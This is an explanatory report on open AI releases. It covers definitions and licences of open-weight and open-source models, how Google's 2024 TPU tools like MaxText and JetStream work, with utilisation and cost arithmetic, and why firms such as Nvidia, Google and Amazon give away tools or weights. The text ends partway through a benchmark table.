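# Open AI development tools and the debate over releasing frontier models openly

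## What can be made open in an AI system

Open AI development is the practice of publishing parts of an AI system so that other people can use, study, change and share them. The parts range from software tools, which programmers have shared freely for decades, to whole models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. Developers, researchers and governments disagree most about whether anyone should publish frontier models, the models at or near the highest general capability of their time. The disagreement is harder to follow because people use the word "open" for very different releases.

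### From data to an answer

To train a language model, developers collect documents from across the internet, delete duplicates, filter out harmful material and try to balance topics and sources (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A developer can publish the finished dataset, the code that filtered it, or only a description. Outsiders who have the dataset can search it for a particular novel or check whether it contained the answers to a test before the model took the test, but those who have only a description must trust the developer.

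A developer can also release the training code. This code sets up a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets these weights, which determine what the model does. The code feeds in a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the true next token got probability p, the code counts an error of −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The code then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Anyone with the training code can see how the developer did all this and, given data and machines, can use it to train a different model.

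The hardware is the hardest part of an AI system to make open, because nobody can download it. Training runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Bengio and colleagues say the first and largest phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. Strong models can also be trained on fewer. The French company Mistral trained Large 4, a model with a trillion weights, in roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Even 4,000 chips are far out of reach for most people who might download the code.

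Training produces a file of numbers called weights. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) reports that Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion of them. At half a byte each, they take up about 550 gigabytes. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to make it follow instructions, write better code or refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning changes the same weights. A person who downloads the weights can run the model on their own hardware, fine-tune it again, examine its internal calculations and keep the copy permanently, but they cannot read the training data or method from the weights.

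Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Inference software loads the model's weights onto accelerators and turns a question into tokens. It then repeatedly computes probabilities for the next token, picks one and adds it to the text until the answer is complete. Two free programs, vLLM and SGLang, can run models from many developers, but they can't produce answers without a model's weights.

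Most people use a model through a service, without handling its weights, code or data. The company that runs the service adds a chat window, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring for abuse. GPT-5 is a model, for example, and ChatGPT is the system around it. Downloading a model's weights does not include these additions. A closed model has private weights, and people can use it only through a service run by its developer or a partner. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code.

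### Four kinds of release, and their licences

| What the developer publishes | Example | What a recipient can do | What the recipient still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools without a model | vLLM; the tools Google released in April 2024 | Train or run models | Data and accelerators for training, or somebody else's weights |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | Mistral Large 4 | Run and adapt the model within the licence's limits | The uses that the licence rules out; a way to check how the developer made the model |
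| Weights under a permissive licence | Weights under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence | Run, adapt, share and sell the model | A way to check how the developer made the model |
| Weights, data and code under open licences | OLMo, from the research institute Ai2 | All of that, plus audit the data and train a similar model | The accelerators to do so |

A permissive licence allows any use, including commercial use, and requires little beyond keeping the licence text attached. Restrictive licences withhold some of these permissions. Mistral's licence for Large 4 is an adapted version of the permissive MIT licence, and KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes it as free until you sell hosting of the model. Mistral sells access to Large 4 itself, so the clause makes commercial sense. A lawyer also has to read each custom licence. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Richard Fontana, a lawyer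 at the open-source software company Red Hat, complains of unfamiliar terms, unclear drafting and a legal risk that real open-source licences do not carry.

The familiar MIT and Apache 2.0 licences were written for code, but weights are data. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) points out that most permissive licences never mention data directly and do not address the right to modify and redistribute weights. In principle, a developer might demand royalties after a model had become popular, and the paper calls the matter an untested legal grey area. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, wrote OpenMDW to close this gap. The licence, now in version 1.1, is permissive and covers weights, code, documentation and data in a single text.

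### What counts as open source

For ordinary software the term has a settled meaning, because the Open Source Initiative keeps a definition and a list of licences that meet it. Its definition for AI starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Somebody who wants to exercise these freedoms needs materials to work with, so the definition requires three things:

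- the weights and other parameters
- the complete code used to train and run the system
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

A model is open source if its developer releases the weights, the code and the information about training data that people need to study, change and share it, under a licence that permits this.

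The third requirement caused the most argument because it asks for information about the data but not always for the data itself. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to critics, the Open Source Initiative says that developers must share whatever data they legally can and describe the rest in detail. It argues that a hospital cannot publish patient records, and that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to the small niche of models trained only on open data. Critics reply, correctly, that nobody can fully reproduce or inspect a model without everything it learned from. The Initiative accepts this loss so that fields like medicine can have open-source models at all.

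The Linux Foundation, by contrast, grades releases. LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) lists 17 components of a model's development and sorts releases into three classes. Class III, the lowest, requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, test results and short documents describing the model and its data. Class II adds the code for training, inference and evaluation, which lets outsiders check the developer's benchmark claims. Class I adds the datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and weights saved partway through training. A model trained on patient records could therefore meet the Initiative's definition and still struggle to reach Class I.

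The Initiative's definition is pass or fail. The Linux Foundation's classes measure how complete a release is, but a release qualifies for a class only if every required component carries an open licence. Large 4 would miss even Class III because of its hosting clause, no matter what else Mistral published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes both schemes as treating openness as a spectrum, which is not quite how either works.

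Most models called "open source" fail these tests, usually because the developer publishes the weights but keeps the training code and data. Some also fail on the licence, such as Meta's Llama models, which have restrictive conditions and come with inference code only. Volunteers tested existing models against the Initiative's definition. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. About 5,000 new models appear each day on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them, and developers release little beyond the weights, according to a presentation at the Swedish research centre SciLifeLab (2025).

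The loose usage survives partly because many users want the weights. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, found "purists", some of whom demand everything needed to rebuild a model, and pragmatists who welcome any release they can use. James Landay of Stanford University disagrees with the pragmatists. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he argues that releasing weights does not reveal how a developer built the model or what went into it: "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." The dispute has reached governments, and in June 2026 the G7 digital ministers called for a shared vocabulary.

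### Why weights are a different matter from tools

When a company publishes an excellent training library, it saves users some engineering time, but they still need the data, the accelerators and several hundred million dollars to train a leading model. If the company publishes the weights of its best model, users need only enough hardware for inference, which anyone can rent, because the company has already paid for the training.

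Arguments about tools are mostly about business and engineering, such as whose chips the tools favour or who fixes the bugs. The argument over frontier weights is about what people can do with the model once they download it. The hosted service's filters and monitoring don't cover downloaded copies, and a user can remove trained-in refusals by fine-tuning the model again.

The line between open tools and open weights is a little blurred. A 550-gigabyte file of weights would be useless to nearly everyone without free inference software, and a good fine-tuning library works as well for removing a model's refusals as for teaching it legal drafting. But how much harm anyone can do with these tools depends on which weights are available.

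Developers also cannot take back weights once they have released them. Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, which stops casual users, but anyone who has a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anybody install it. Published code cannot be recalled either, though developers rarely have reason to regret releasing a training library. A company that runs a closed model can patch it, ban a customer or switch it off. A government can also order the company to shut the model down, which would not work for a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. In 2026, Stanford HAI reports, an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline.

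A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, as Tse and colleagues note, but can never take them back. A developer who is unsure whether a model is dangerous therefore has a reason to wait. But waiting delays or prevents good uses of the weights, and a closed model stays closed only as long as nobody steals it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

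### Who releases what in late 2026

Two of the largest open-weight releases of autumn 2026 were closed at first. Mistral offered Large 4 as a preview through its own service on 6 October and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities. Mistral released the weights on 29 October, after further training had raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November.

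On 1 December, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house, under its own licence. Nvidia, which sells most of its chips to people who run models, has chosen a permissive licence, OpenMDW. By August, 19 of its models used that licence, including the 550-billion-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to *For Approval*, the licence's submission to the Open Source Initiative.

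Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed, and the best open-weight models trail those models by months. OpenAI and Google do publish weights for less capable models, including OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, and Google's Gemma series.

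## The tools Google released in April 2024 and how they work

On 9 April 2024, at its Cloud Next conference, Google announced several free tools for training and running AI models. Lohmeyer (2024), in *What’s new with Google Cloud’s AI Hypercomputer architecture*, described four of them:

- MaxText is example code for training language models. It already existed, and Google added Gemma, GPT-3, Llama 2 and Mistral to the models it covers.
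- MaxDiffusion is example code for models that generate images.
- JetStream is an inference engine, a program that runs a finished language model for many users at once.
- Optimum-TPU, which Google developed with Hugging Face, lets people who use Hugging Face's software run models on TPUs.

Two of the four tools, JetStream and Optimum-TPU, could do much less at launch than their descriptions suggested. According to Digital Watch's *Google expands open source AI offerings*, JetStream worked only on TPUs, and Google promised to add GPU support later. Lohmeyer presented Optimum-TPU as a package for training and running models, but according to Best of AI's summary of TechCrunch's report, it could run only Gemma 7B and could not train any model. MaxText and MaxDiffusion worked on both TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, although an early introduction to MaxText described its GPU support as a preview.

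Google's April 2024 release contained software but no new model weights. Most of the software made Google's chips, which the company rents out by the hour, easier to use.

### From a JAX program to a chip

Google wrote MaxText and MaxDiffusion in JAX, a free Python library for large numerical calculations. *Building production AI on Google Cloud TPUs with JAX* (Iyer and Kilaru, 2025) lists Anthropic, xAI and Apple among the other companies that build models with JAX.

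A developer starts by writing a Python function, such as one layer of a simple neural network. This layer multiplies its inputs x by a table of weights W, adds a second set of weights b, and replaces any negative result with zero: max(0, xW + b). Python would normally carry out these operations one after another. JAX instead runs the function once with placeholders, which have a size but no values, and records every operation in a graph that shows which operations need the results of others. JAX can also use the function to derive the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, so the developer doesn't have to write it by hand.

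JAX passes the graph to XLA, a compiler, which is a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip. Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* describes three stages:

1. XLA converts the graph into a general form and makes improvements that would help on any chip. One of these is fusion. Without fusion, the chip would write the result of xW to memory, read it back to add b, write it again, and read it again to remove the negatives. XLA merges the three operations so that the intermediate results never leave the chip's fastest memory.
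2. A part of XLA that is specific to the chip translates the improved graph into a lower-level form, close to what the hardware does.
3. XLA turns this into machine code. On a TPU, the code packs several instructions into one very long instruction, and different units of the chip carry them out at the same time.

Large models don't fit on one chip, so XLA also has to divide the work. The developer writes the program as if for a single machine and adds notes about how to split the large tables. Suppose the developer splits W by columns among eight chips. Every chip then runs the same program on its own eighth of W and produces an eighth of the outputs. If the next operation needs all the outputs, XLA inserts a step in which the chips exchange them. Engineers call this approach "single program, multiple data". A good compiler has the chips calculate one result while they exchange another, because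 a chip costs just as much per hour while it waits for data.

The usual alternative to a compiler is a library of kernels, small programs that engineers tune by hand for one operation on one kind of chip. Google Cloud reasonably argues that kernels suit established designs but hold back new ones, since someone must first write a new kernel. Hand-tuned code can still perform better, however, and Google Cloud itself cites research in which hand-written code for a whole model raised inference throughput on GPUs by more than 22% in some cases. Google therefore also offers Pallas, an extension of JAX for writing kernels by hand.

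### MaxText and the speed of training

MaxText is meant for developers to copy and modify. It includes definitions of well-known models, along with code that feeds in data, runs the training steps, saves progress and spreads the work across many chips.

MaxText supports GPT-3's architecture but does not include its weights, which OpenAI has never published. Its source file for GPT-3 defines the network's layers and how they connect, then fills them with fresh starting values for training. MaxText offers this architecture in four sizes, from OpenAI's original 175 billion weights down to a toy version with 52,000. In each case, the developer gets an untrained network that can't write a sentence. For Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, by contrast, developers can download the weights from the companies that made the models and continue training from there.

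Google probably included GPT-3 for benchmarking. MLPerf, an industry contest for AI hardware, had a task of training a GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights, and Google Cloud used its results on that task to show how well its chips work together.

Training costs so much that developers want to know how much of the hardware's computing capacity they are using. The standard measure is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. MaxText's *Performance metrics* defines MFU as the number of operations per second the model needs, divided by the number the chips could perform at their peak. An MFU of 25% means perfect software could train the model four times faster on the same chips, though no software reaches 100% in practice.

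For a language model, the operations are easy to estimate. Each token passes through the network once, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. So a model with N weights needs about 6N operations for each training token:

MFU ≈ (6 × N × tokens per second) ÷ (chips × peak operations per second per chip)

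MaxText's *Optimized models tiering* gives figures for training Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion weights, on 256 Trillium chips, Google's sixth generation of TPU. Each chip processed about 900 tokens a second, for a total of about 230,400. Training therefore required 6 × 70 billion × 230,400, or about 97 million billion, operations a second. Each chip can perform 918 trillion operations a second, or about 235 million billion for all 256, so the MFU is 41.2%.

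MaxText reports 43.8%. The gap comes mostly from attention, the part of the network in which each token draws on other tokens, because attention needs operations beyond the 6N. A Google post reprinted by AIPressRoom gives the number of these extra operations per token as 12 × layers × heads × head size × sequence length, where a head is one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads of size 128, and the test used sequences of 4,096 tokens, so attention adds about 32 billion operations to the 420 billion from 6N. Including them raises the MFU to 44.3%.

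But a token can draw only on tokens that came before it, so half of those attention operations are unnecessary. MaxText stopped counting that half in July 2025. The new count gives an MFU of 42.8%, and the published figure lies between the two. The difference is small here because the sequences are short. MaxText's developers estimate that attention makes up around 10% of all operations at 8,000 tokens and perhaps 90% at 128,000. With very long texts, a team using the old count could therefore report nearly twice the MFU of a team using the new one, even if both trained at the same speed.

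A chip with a higher MFU can also be slower. On 512 older TPU v5p chips, MaxText trained the same model at 65.4% MFU but only 692 tokens per second per chip. Trillium was 30% faster despite its lower MFU, because its peak computing speed is twice as high.

A higher MFU lowers the cost of a job. At 230,400 tokens per second, the 256 Trillium chips take 50 days to process a trillion tokens. Pump's *Google Cloud TPU*, a price guide from a company that sells cloud discounts, lists Trillium at $2.70 per chip-hour without a long-term commitment, so the job would cost about $830,000. If better software raised the MFU from 43.8% to 60%, the same job would take 37 days and cost about $225,000 less.

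Adding chips usually lowers the MFU because the chips spend more time exchanging data. Google tested this on TPU v5e, a cheaper chip grouped in pods of 256. In the setup that Google Cloud describes, each pod held a full copy of the model, split among its chips, and the pods worked on different data. According to the early MaxText introduction, a 32-billion-weight model reached an MFU of 66.9% on one pod and 60.4% on 32 pods, or 8,192 chips. The MFU of a 128-billion-weight model fell further, from 56.1% to 46.3%. According to the same introduction, MaxText's MFU matched that of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's highly tuned training code, and was more than three times that of NanoGPT, a popular program that its developer deliberately kept simple.

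MaxText runs on NVIDIA GPUs as well as Google's own chips. NVIDIA publishes instructions for using it, along with a test in which 128 GPUs trained Llama 3 70B at 1,052 tokens per second each. At that rate, the 128 GPUs would take 86 days to train on a trillion tokens.

### MaxDiffusion and the price of an image

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it over several steps, guided by the user's description. MaxDiffusion contains JAX versions of such models, including Stable Diffusion. Flux, a text-to-image model with 12 billion weights, was added later.

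Lee (2025), in *From LLMs to image generation*, reported that MaxDiffusion on Trillium could generate 1,000 images for 22 cents, 35% less than on TPU v5e. Most customers would pay more, for two reasons. Google used its price for customers who commit to three years; Pump lists a v5e chip at $0.54 an hour with such a commitment and $1.20 without. The model also took only four steps per image, compared with 20 in Google's speed test of the same model, and more steps require more computation.

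### How JetStream produced answers

JetStream, like any inference engine for language models, worked in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processed the user's prompt. The chip can work on all the prompt's tokens together because they are known at the start. In the second, called decode, the engine generated the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before.

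Decode uses a chip inefficiently because the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and for a single user it does only two operations with each weight. *Performance deep dive of Gemma on Google Cloud* (Meshram and Singh, 2024) gives a rule of thumb that the chip's arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only when it processes more tokens at once than its peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. A v5e chip performs 197 trillion operations a second and reads about 0.82 trillion bytes a second, so the threshold is about 240 tokens. A 1,000-token prompt is well above that, but a single user's decode step processes only one token, so the chip spends nearly all of its time waiting for memory.

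The remedy is to serve many users in one batch, so that the chip reads the weights once to produce one token for every user. The simplest method is to finish every request in a batch before starting the next batch, but that wastes a lot of capacity. If one user needs 20 tokens and another needs 1,000, the first user's place sits empty for 980 steps. With continuous batching, the engine removes completed answers after each step and puts waiting requests in their places.

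The batch size depends on memory, much of which goes to the key-value cache. In each attention layer, the model calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To generate the next token, the model compares the latest token with the keys of the earlier tokens, then mixes their values according to how well the keys match. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the engine stores them in the cache instead of recalculating them for every new token.

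This cache gets large. Gemma 7B has 28 layers with 16 heads each, and every head stores a 256-number key and a 256-number value for each token. That is 2 × 28 × 16 × 256, or 229,376 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a conversation of 2,048 tokens takes up 0.94 gigabytes. Google's *JetStream MaxText Inference on v5e Cloud TPU VM User Guide* recommends eight v5e chips for Gemma 7B and sets a batch of 11 requests per chip, or 88 in total. If all 88 grew to 2,048 tokens, their caches would take up 83 of the 128 gigabytes on the eight chips, and the model's weights would occupy some of the rest.

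Quantisation shrinks the cache by storing each number less precisely. Int8 quantisation uses one byte per number instead of two. The software finds the largest number in a group, say 6.35, and divides it by 127 to get a scale of 0.05. It then rounds every number in the group to the nearest whole multiple of that scale and stores the multiplier. A value of 1.23 is stored as 25, which the software later reads as 1.25. These small errors can make answers slightly worse, but the cache takes half the space and the chip can read it in half the time. Engines can quantise the weights in the same way.

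Google kept improving JetStream after launch. In October 2024, *AI Hypercomputer software updates* (Singh and Pichika, 2024) reported that a quantised cache and a new attention kernel for "ragged" batches, in which requests have different lengths, had made it up to twice as fast on v5e. Google's April test had already used an int8 cache, so it is hard to say how much of this gain came on top of the speeds advertised then.

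By May 2025, JetStream could also run prefill and decode on separate chips. When the two stages share chips, one user's long prompt can delay other users' next tokens. Lee describes a test with Llama 2 70B on 16 Trillium chips, eight for each stage. Compared with a single server switching between the stages, this setup cut the wait for the first token to about a seventh and produced later tokens nearly three times faster.

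### The cost of a million tokens

The price of running a model follows from the speed of a chip and its hourly rent:

cost per million tokens = price per chip-hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 3,600)

Before JetStream, PyTorch's developers reported 42 tokens per second per chip for Llama 2 70B on Google's TPUs. That is 151,200 tokens per chip each hour. A million tokens would cost $7.94 at the v5e's price of $1.20 an hour, or $3.57 at the three-year commitment price of $0.54 an hour.

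A later figure comes from Osmos, which used JetStream and vLLM on Trillium. In Lee's post, its chief executive reports more than 3,500 tokens per second per node (one rented machine with several chips) for models of about 70 billion weights. Google rents Trillium machines with up to eight chips. At 3,500 tokens per second, an eight-chip node would cost $21.60 an hour and produce 12.6 million tokens, or $1.71 per million. If the node had only four chips, the cost would be half that. Prices also vary by location. heise online's *KI-Chips* gives $2.97 per chip-hour in Amsterdam, which would raise the eight-chip cost to $1.89 per million tokens.

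The drop from $7.94 to $1.71 does not measure JetStream's quality, because a Trillium chip has more than four times the peak speed of a v5e, the models were only similar in size, and Osmos also used vLLM. Lee provides a better comparison of the chips, with JetStream running on both. Trillium produced 2.9 times as many tokens per second as v5e for Llama 2 70B, but it costs 2.25 times as much per hour without a commitment, so it produced only about 29% more tokens per dollar.

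These calculations also assume a busy server. Meshram and Singh sent their test server between 1 and 256 requests a second. As the request rate rose, batches grew and total output increased, but each user waited longer for each token. Past a certain point, new requests joined a queue and output stopped rising. A company that wants fast answers has to keep traffic below that point, and a server with half the traffic costs twice as much per token.

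### "Up to 3x" compared with what?

In his announcement, Lohmeyer promised "up to 3x higher inferences per dollar on Gemma 7B and other open models" but did not name a baseline. According to Best of AI's summary of the TechCrunch report, it was unclear how Google had arrived at the number.

Meshram and Singh explained the per-dollar claim the next day. They ran Gemma 7B on eight v5e chips, with prompts and answers of up to 1,024 tokens, and compared JetStream with Google's older software, which they called the "prior TPU inference stack". JetStream processed up to three times as many tokens per dollar. Both ran on the same chips at the same rental price, so the claim means that JetStream was up to three times as fast.

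This is an improvement for people who already used TPUs, but it doesn't help anyone choose between TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, because Google didn't test any GPUs. Readers couldn't make the comparison themselves either, because Meshram and Singh published only ratios, not tokens per second. They also didn't name the older software or make clear whether it used int8, as JetStream did. If it didn't, part of the gain came from quantisation, which other engines can use too. They gave results only for Gemma 7B, so they published no evidence for the "other open models".

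The same post contains a second "up to 3x" claim, for training, which is weaker. Meshram and Singh compared the cost of training Gemma 7B with MaxText on TPUs to the cost of training Llama 2 7B on GPUs, which they calculated from Meta's published GPU hours. The models, chips, software and prices all differed, and they say the difference in cost can't be attributed to any one of these factors.

### What became of the tools

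Google stopped developing JetStream less than two years after releasing it. The project's own page, AI-Hypercomputer's *JetStream*, has a notice that Google would archive the code on 1 February 2026 and had moved its main functions to a new project, tpu-inference. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an automatic index of software projects, recorded the last change to the code on 5 January 2026 and had shown no others as of late October. The companion code for running PyTorch models stopped changing in December 2025. JetStream never gained its promised GPU support, which the page still lists as a future plan open to volunteers. The Apache 2.0 licence still lets anyone copy and use the code, but they will have to fix its bugs themselves.

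Hugging Face archived Optimum-TPU at about the same time, on 23 January 2026, and directed users to tpu-inference for running models and to Accelerate, its general training library. The project had outgrown its early limits by then. Hugging Face's *Optimum-TPU* lists support for Llama models of up to 70 billion weights and for fine-tuning smaller Llama and Gemma models.

vLLM, a free inference program that many developers already used on GPUs, replaced both tools. It already had an early TPU version when a small team of Google engineers and vLLM developers set out in February 2025 to build a fast one for its redesigned core. vLLM was awkward to adapt because it ran separate programs on separate chips, as is common on GPUs, while XLA works best with a single program for all the chips. The team's version relied on PyTorch/XLA, which connects Google's compiler to PyTorch, the Python library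 in which most AI researchers write their models.

tpu-inference replaced that design. It translates every model through JAX, even one that a developer wrote in PyTorch, and it uses the single-program approach throughout. In a post for vLLM, the Google team reports that the switch to JAX alone raised throughput by about 20%, with no change to the models' code. In total, the new version was between two and nearly five times as fast as the prototype of February 2025. As with JetStream, the baseline was Google's own earlier software.

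The main advantage for users is that they can move between GPUs and TPUs without learning a new program, because the same commands start the server and send it requests on either chip. JetStream couldn't offer this because it ran only on TPUs. On its page *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)*, Google now recommends vLLM for language models and MaxDiffusion for images. Google is also working with RadixArk, a company that helps maintain SGLang, to bring all of SGLang's features to TPUs, according to LMSYS's *RadixArk Joins Forces with Google to Bring Full SGLang Features to TPUs* (2026).

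MaxText has done much better. Its 2026 updates include support for the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and in August it added a method for training across groups of TPUs with slow connections between them. It also supports OpenAI's gpt-oss models, this time including the weights, because OpenAI published them. MaxText now concentrates on training and leaves large-scale inference to vLLM.

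Since October 2025, MaxText has also handled the later stages of training through Tunix, a newer Google library. Tunix supports both fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. Google Cloud acknowledges that free tools for this work had almost all been for PyTorch and GPUs.

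The largest remaining obstacle for TPUs was PyTorch support. In April 2024, Google provided it through PyTorch/XLA, but its engineers later had trouble tuning vLLM that way. Google has since released TorchTPU for developers who want to keep working in PyTorch, and Google Cloud's *TorchTPU is Now Available* lists PyTorch beside JAX as a way to train models on TPUs.

Outside tests of TPUs have also begun to appear. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reported in September that TPUs achieved up to 50% better performance per dollar in InferenceX, a benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. That figure is lower than Google's "up to 3x", but SemiAnalysis doesn't sell the chips.

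## How giving away tools and models can pay a large company

Google rents out the chips that its free tools run on, so a free tool can still make money for Google. Economists call two products complements if people tend to buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. In *Strategy Letter V*, Spolsky (2002) used this textbook idea to explain why large companies were paying programmers to write software and give it away. Gwern, in *Laws of Tech*, thinks that Spolsky, a former Microsoft manager, probably got the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

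Spolsky advised companies to turn their products' complements into commodities, goods that many competing sellers offer in nearly identical form. Microsoft did this with the personal computer. When it licensed an operating system to IBM, it kept the right to license the same system to other manufacturers. Hundreds of companies were soon selling near-copies of IBM's PC at thin margins, and every machine needed an operating system.

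The strategy can also fail. Netscape gave away its web browser in the 1990s to sell more server software, but that software sold poorly and a later owner dropped it. Sun sold computers, yet it promoted Java, which let the same program run on anybody's computer and so made Sun's machines easier to replace.

### A worked example

Suppose that customers always need one unit of model use together with one unit of computing, and that the amount they buy depends on the combined price:

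units sold = 100 − (model price + computing price)

A unit of computing costs 20 to supply. A unit of model use costs nothing, because the developer has already paid for the training.

In the first case, two separate companies sell the model and the computing, and each chooses the price that maximizes its own profit. If the computing price is c and the model price is m, the model seller's profit is m × (100 − m − c), which is largest when m = (100 − c) ÷ 2. The computing seller's profit is (c − 20) × (100 − m − c), which is largest when c = (120 − m) ÷ 2. The only prices that satisfy both equations are 26.7 for the model and 46.7 for computing.

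| | Model price | Computing price | Customer pays | Units sold | Computing seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sellers | 26.7 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 26.7 | 711 |
| Free model | 0 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |
| One company owns both | Sold as a bundle | Sold as a bundle | 60 | 40 | 1,600 (from the bundle) |

With separate sellers, the combined price is higher than the one that would earn them the most in total, because each seller ignores the other's lost sales when it raises its own price. A free model removes this problem. The computing seller can raise its price to 60 and still sell 50% more units, because customers pay less in total. It gains about 889, so it would pay up to that much for a free model to be available. The model seller would lose only 711, so the computing seller could buy it out, give the model away and still make a net gain.

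A company that owns both products also earns 1,600 by charging 60 for the bundle, so it doesn't need to give its model away. Publishing the weights could even hurt it, since customers could then run the model on another company's chips.

The gain also shrinks when several companies sell computing. If two of them split the market evenly and charge the same prices as before, a free model is worth about 444 to each. If the model costs 600 to build, a single computing seller would pay for it, but neither of the two would pay alone, because half the benefit would go to a rival that had spent nothing. If they compete so hard that computing sells at its cost of 20, neither earns anything from the free model. The argument is therefore strongest for a company that dominates computing and sells few models.

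### Nvidia

Nvidia comes closest to that description. According to its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, data-centre products brought in $115.2 billion of its $130.5 billion revenue. When a company downloads a free model and rents Nvidia GPUs to run it, Nvidia benefits no matter who trained the model. The permissive licence on its own Nemotron models also makes sense, because Nvidia has little to gain from charging a hosting company for a model when that company will need chips anyway.

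Nvidia's reason for training its own models is unclear, since others publish better ones. In Amazon's tests of December 2026, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved about 4% of a set of software tasks, while the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 59%. Amazon is a competitor, but Nemotron also did much worse than Meta's own model in Meta's tests. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that Nemotron scored 27.2 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, and Meta's model scored 61.8. Nemotron can't be adding much demand for chips among customers who want the strongest free model.

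Nvidia probably values its fully open model family as insurance. Other developers can stop publishing their weights, as Meta did for a while, and Nvidia would sell less if most customers came to rely on closed models running on the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. The open models also give Nvidia's customers a starting point for building their own, even if they score poorly on hard programming tasks.

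### Google

Google owns both products in the worked example, and its handling of Gemini, its best model, fits the example's prediction. Google keeps Gemini closed, runs it on its own TPUs and charges people to use it.

Google's free tools support its other business, renting TPUs to people who want to train or run their own models. The obstacle is CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on Nvidia's GPUs. CUDA is also free, but it is built for Nvidia's chips, and developers have written code for it since 2007. Spolsky counted the time people spend learning a product and converting to it as part of its price, so by his measure a TPU can be more expensive than a GPU even if it costs less per hour.

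Spolsky also observed that software can easily make hardware interchangeable, because a thin layer of code can hide the differences between machines. JAX, vLLM and TorchTPU do this for TPUs. Google risks repeating Sun's mistake, since anyone who can easily move from GPUs to TPUs can also move back. But Nvidia has far more customers to lose, so easy switching should help Google on balance. Google's decision to archive JetStream, one of its April 2024 tools, supports this. JetStream had tied users to TPUs, and Google replaced it with vLLM, which runs on both kinds of chip.

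Google's release of Gemma is harder to explain, because the model's weights can run on a laptop or in a competitor's cloud, where Google earns nothing from the computing. *AWS Adds 18 Open-Weight Models to Supercharge Bedrock's AI Stack* (Ticong, 2025) lists Google among the companies whose models Amazon added to Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Google gives up little by publishing Gemma, because free models of similar size already exist and customers wouldn't pay much for another. In return, it gets developers who know its models and may later pay for Gemini, though there is little public evidence on how many do.

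### Amazon and the clouds that host other people's models

Amazon also owns both products. It rents out computing, designs its own Trainium chips and trains its own models. Earlier, it sold customers exclusive access to partly trained versions of its Nova models through a service called Nova Forge, so that they could mix in their own data. Then, in December 2026, it published the weights of Ergo.

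| Test (score out of 100) | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE, Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 4.1 | 85.3 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 3.7 | 71.3 |
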